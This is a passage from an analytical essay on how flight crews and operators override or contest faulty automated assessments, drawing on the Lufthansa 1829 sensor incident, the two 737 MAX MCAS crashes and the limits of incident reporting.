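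The control room first told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. Restoring them required a complete restart of the control system, which would have left the operators with even fewer functions for an unknown length of time. The restart would have been much safer an hour earlier, but the operators now considered the grid too precarious and decided against it.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

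The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 corrected an automated assessment by switching off part of its input. On 5 November 2014, their Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when its flight computers began pushing the nose down.

The A321's computers were acting on a false angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so a protection system lowers the nose when the angle passes a limit. BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's air accident investigators, describes how two of the aircraft's three angle sensors froze at almost the same value about eight minutes after take-off.

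The limit falls as the aircraft speeds up. By 08:03:52, when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, it had dropped to 4.2°, but the computers were still calculating an angle of 4.5° from the frozen sensors. The protection activated at once. The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft kept descending, eventually reaching 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over after about 45 seconds and stopped the descent by pulling the stick all the way back.

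The computers were designed to catch a faulty sensor by comparing each value with the average of all three and rejecting any that differed too much. Because two sensors had frozen at nearly the same angle, the computers rejected the working one about a minute after the descent began. The cockpit assistant that Ganeriwala and colleagues describe could make the same mistake, since it also relies on a majority of its sensors.

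The crew had good evidence that the computers were wrong. The warning band on the speed display had risen unusually quickly, and the aircraft wasn't responding normally to the stick. They also used the handbook's figures for pitch and engine power to confirm that the airspeed reading was correct. But the handbook had no procedure for their situation, and the fault display indicated a problem with sensor 3, the one that worked.

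The crew could keep the aircraft level only by holding the stick more than halfway back. They reset two of the flight computers, which didn't help, and wrote to the airline's technicians at 08:24. At 08:36 they followed a suggestion to switch off air data unit 3, which processes the signal from sensor 3. Nothing changed, because the computers were already excluding that signal. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and soon added that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59, and the nose-down push stopped 55 minutes after it had started.

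Some of that delay was avoidable. The aircraft had automatically sent the technicians the angle values from all three units at 08:11, so they had the evidence they needed 41 minutes before they suggested the right diagnosis. The crew and the technicians both had enough data but took a long time to look at the right numbers together.

Switching off unit 2 still left the computers without the correct angle, because sensor 1 was frozen and they had already rejected unit 3. The protection system now had too little data, so the computers changed to alternate law, a mode in which that system doesn't operate. Disabling a sensor is therefore a crude way to contest an assessment, because it removes the evidence for a false conclusion without giving the system the correct one or any reason for the change.

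The correction also left the aircraft with only some of its usual protections. In alternate law, the aircraft would no longer have stopped the pilots from stalling it. In return, the pilots got back the autopilot and automatic trim. They spent much of the remaining flight getting used to the changed controls and preparing for the landing, which was uneventful.

On 8 December 2014, Airbus told airlines that crews facing this problem should switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. This is meant to force the change to alternate law, so the crew doesn't have to work out which sensors are frozen. That could save most of the 55 minutes. Airbus warned that in some cases even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping, so another crew might not have had that long.

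### What the 737 MAX crews could see

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed after software called MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

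On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed shortly after take-off. According to EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, the sensor's reading reached 74.5° while the right sensor showed about 15°. The error affected every value calculated from the left sensor. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were too low, while the first officer's were correct. The captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall for almost the entire flight.

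The pilots could compare two sets of instruments and see that they disagreed. This was evidence of a faulty sensor, but it didn't show that the same fault was moving the stabiliser. Lion Air's pilots had even less information, because neither their manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. Boeing had intended the aircraft to show a message when its two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

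### What they could switch off

The pilots had several ways to stop MCAS, at least for a while.

| Action | Effect on MCAS | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the nose with the electric trim switches | Interrupts it | It can start again five seconds later |
| Extend the wing flaps | Keeps it inactive | The aircraft has to fly more slowly |
| Engage the autopilot | Keeps it inactive | The autopilot may use the same faulty sensor |
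| Set the stabiliser switches to "cutout" | Stops it from moving the stabiliser | The pilots' electric trim switches stop working too |

None of these actions corrected the angle reading that MCAS was using. The pilots could override the software, but they could not contest its assessment because they had no control for selecting the other sensor or marking one as faulty.

Some of these options were of limited use to the Ethiopian crew. The autopilot engaged on their third attempt, but the false angle had produced a false minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed. It disconnected after 32 seconds. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and then again after the captain had briefly trimmed it up.

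The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the crew apparently did so at about 05:40:38. Five seconds later, MCAS issued a third command, still responding to a stall that wasn't happening, but the override had worked and the stabiliser didn't move.

However, the stabiliser had stopped in a position that held the nose down, and the pilots had just lost the use of the electric switches that could have moved it back. They pulled on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported that it wasn't working. About a minute before the crash, they reviewed an anti-ice warning and both said "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor. Even if they connected the sensor to the trim problem, they had no way to act on it directly from the cockpit.

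By 05:43:11, the crew had returned the cutout switches to normal, probably because they needed electric trim. They made two short inputs to raise the nose. Ten seconds later MCAS acted again, much as a corrected tank level drifts back when the controller still uses the faulty transmitter's reading. The recordings ended at 05:43:44, less than four minutes after MCAS first activated. Lufthansa's crew, by comparison, waited 28 minutes for the technicians' first useful diagnosis.

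The difference in side effects matters as much as the difference in time. Switching off an air data unit on the A321 removed an input to the protection system and left the pilots able to fly normally. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX blocked an output that the software and the pilots shared, so pilots who stopped the software from using it also lost it themselves. This is a good reason to let operators disable a suspect input without disabling the equipment that the controller moves. At the storage tank, an operator should be able to mark the transmitter as faulty and still work the inlet valve.

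Disabling an input is safer when something can replace it. The 737 MAX had a second, working sensor, but the tank has only one transmitter.

### Corrections that the next crew could not see

The Lion Air crew stopped MCAS for almost three minutes, apparently without realizing they had. When MCAS first pushed the nose down, they extended the flaps again, which kept it inactive. They then retracted the flaps, and it resumed. Because they didn't know why the problem had gone away, they had no reason to keep the flaps extended.

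For the next five minutes, the captain countered MCAS with the electric trim switches more than 20 times. Each input reversed some or all of the stabiliser's movement, but the software reset and moved it again. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were mostly shorter. The stabiliser moved almost to its nose-down limit, and the aircraft crashed about a minute after the handover. An override that an operator must constantly repeat can fail when someone else takes over.

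The night before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. They used the cutout switches, left them off and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported the disagreement between the airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the shaking control column or their use of the cutout switches. Engineers cleaned parts of the air data and control systems, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released it for the morning flight.

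The log included some of the symptoms but not the correction that had kept the aircraft flying. With a note that the stabiliser kept moving until the crew cut its power, the engineers would have had a reason to look beyond the airspeed instruments, and the next crew would have known what had worked. An AI controller could record such an intervention automatically, as Herrmann proposes, and show the unresolved fault to whoever takes over.

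Engineers in Denpasar had installed the faulty sensor that day to fix missing speed and altitude readings. It read about 21° too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. The old sensor had sometimes given no data, which was easier for the aircraft's computers to detect than the new sensor's consistently wrong data.

### What incident reports leave out

The Denpasar crew's successful correction is known in detail only because the aircraft crashed the next day. If engineers had found the bad sensor overnight, few people outside the airline would have heard of the flight. Investigators mostly study accidents and serious incidents, so failed corrections are far more common in their reports than in normal operation. If crews corrected 95 of 100 false readings and had accidents with the other five, the accident reports would describe five failures and no successes.

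Mistaken corrections can also go unnoticed. Most aircraft never come close to stalling, so if a crew wrongly distrusts a working sensor and switches off stall protection, the flight will usually end safely and nobody may ever learn of the mistake. MISO's operator and FirstEnergy's control room also made mistakes, but those came to light because a blackout followed.

Even after a full investigation, experts may disagree about how much human error contributed to an accident. The US accident investigation board criticised the Ethiopian report on the 737 Max crash for paying too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). France's investigators agreed and wanted the report to cover the crew's shortcomings, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). Someone counting operator errors would get different results depending on which account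 they used.

Calculating a success rate would require records of ordinary flights and shifts, including every override and disabled sensor, the reason for it and what a later check found. Such records are hard to compare even for a simple fault. After the Lufthansa incident, BFU received several analyses of routine flight data meant to show how often angle sensors had frozen. The analyses used different methods, which BFU did not fully know, and it was still trying to establish the likelihood of a similar incident when it published its interim report.
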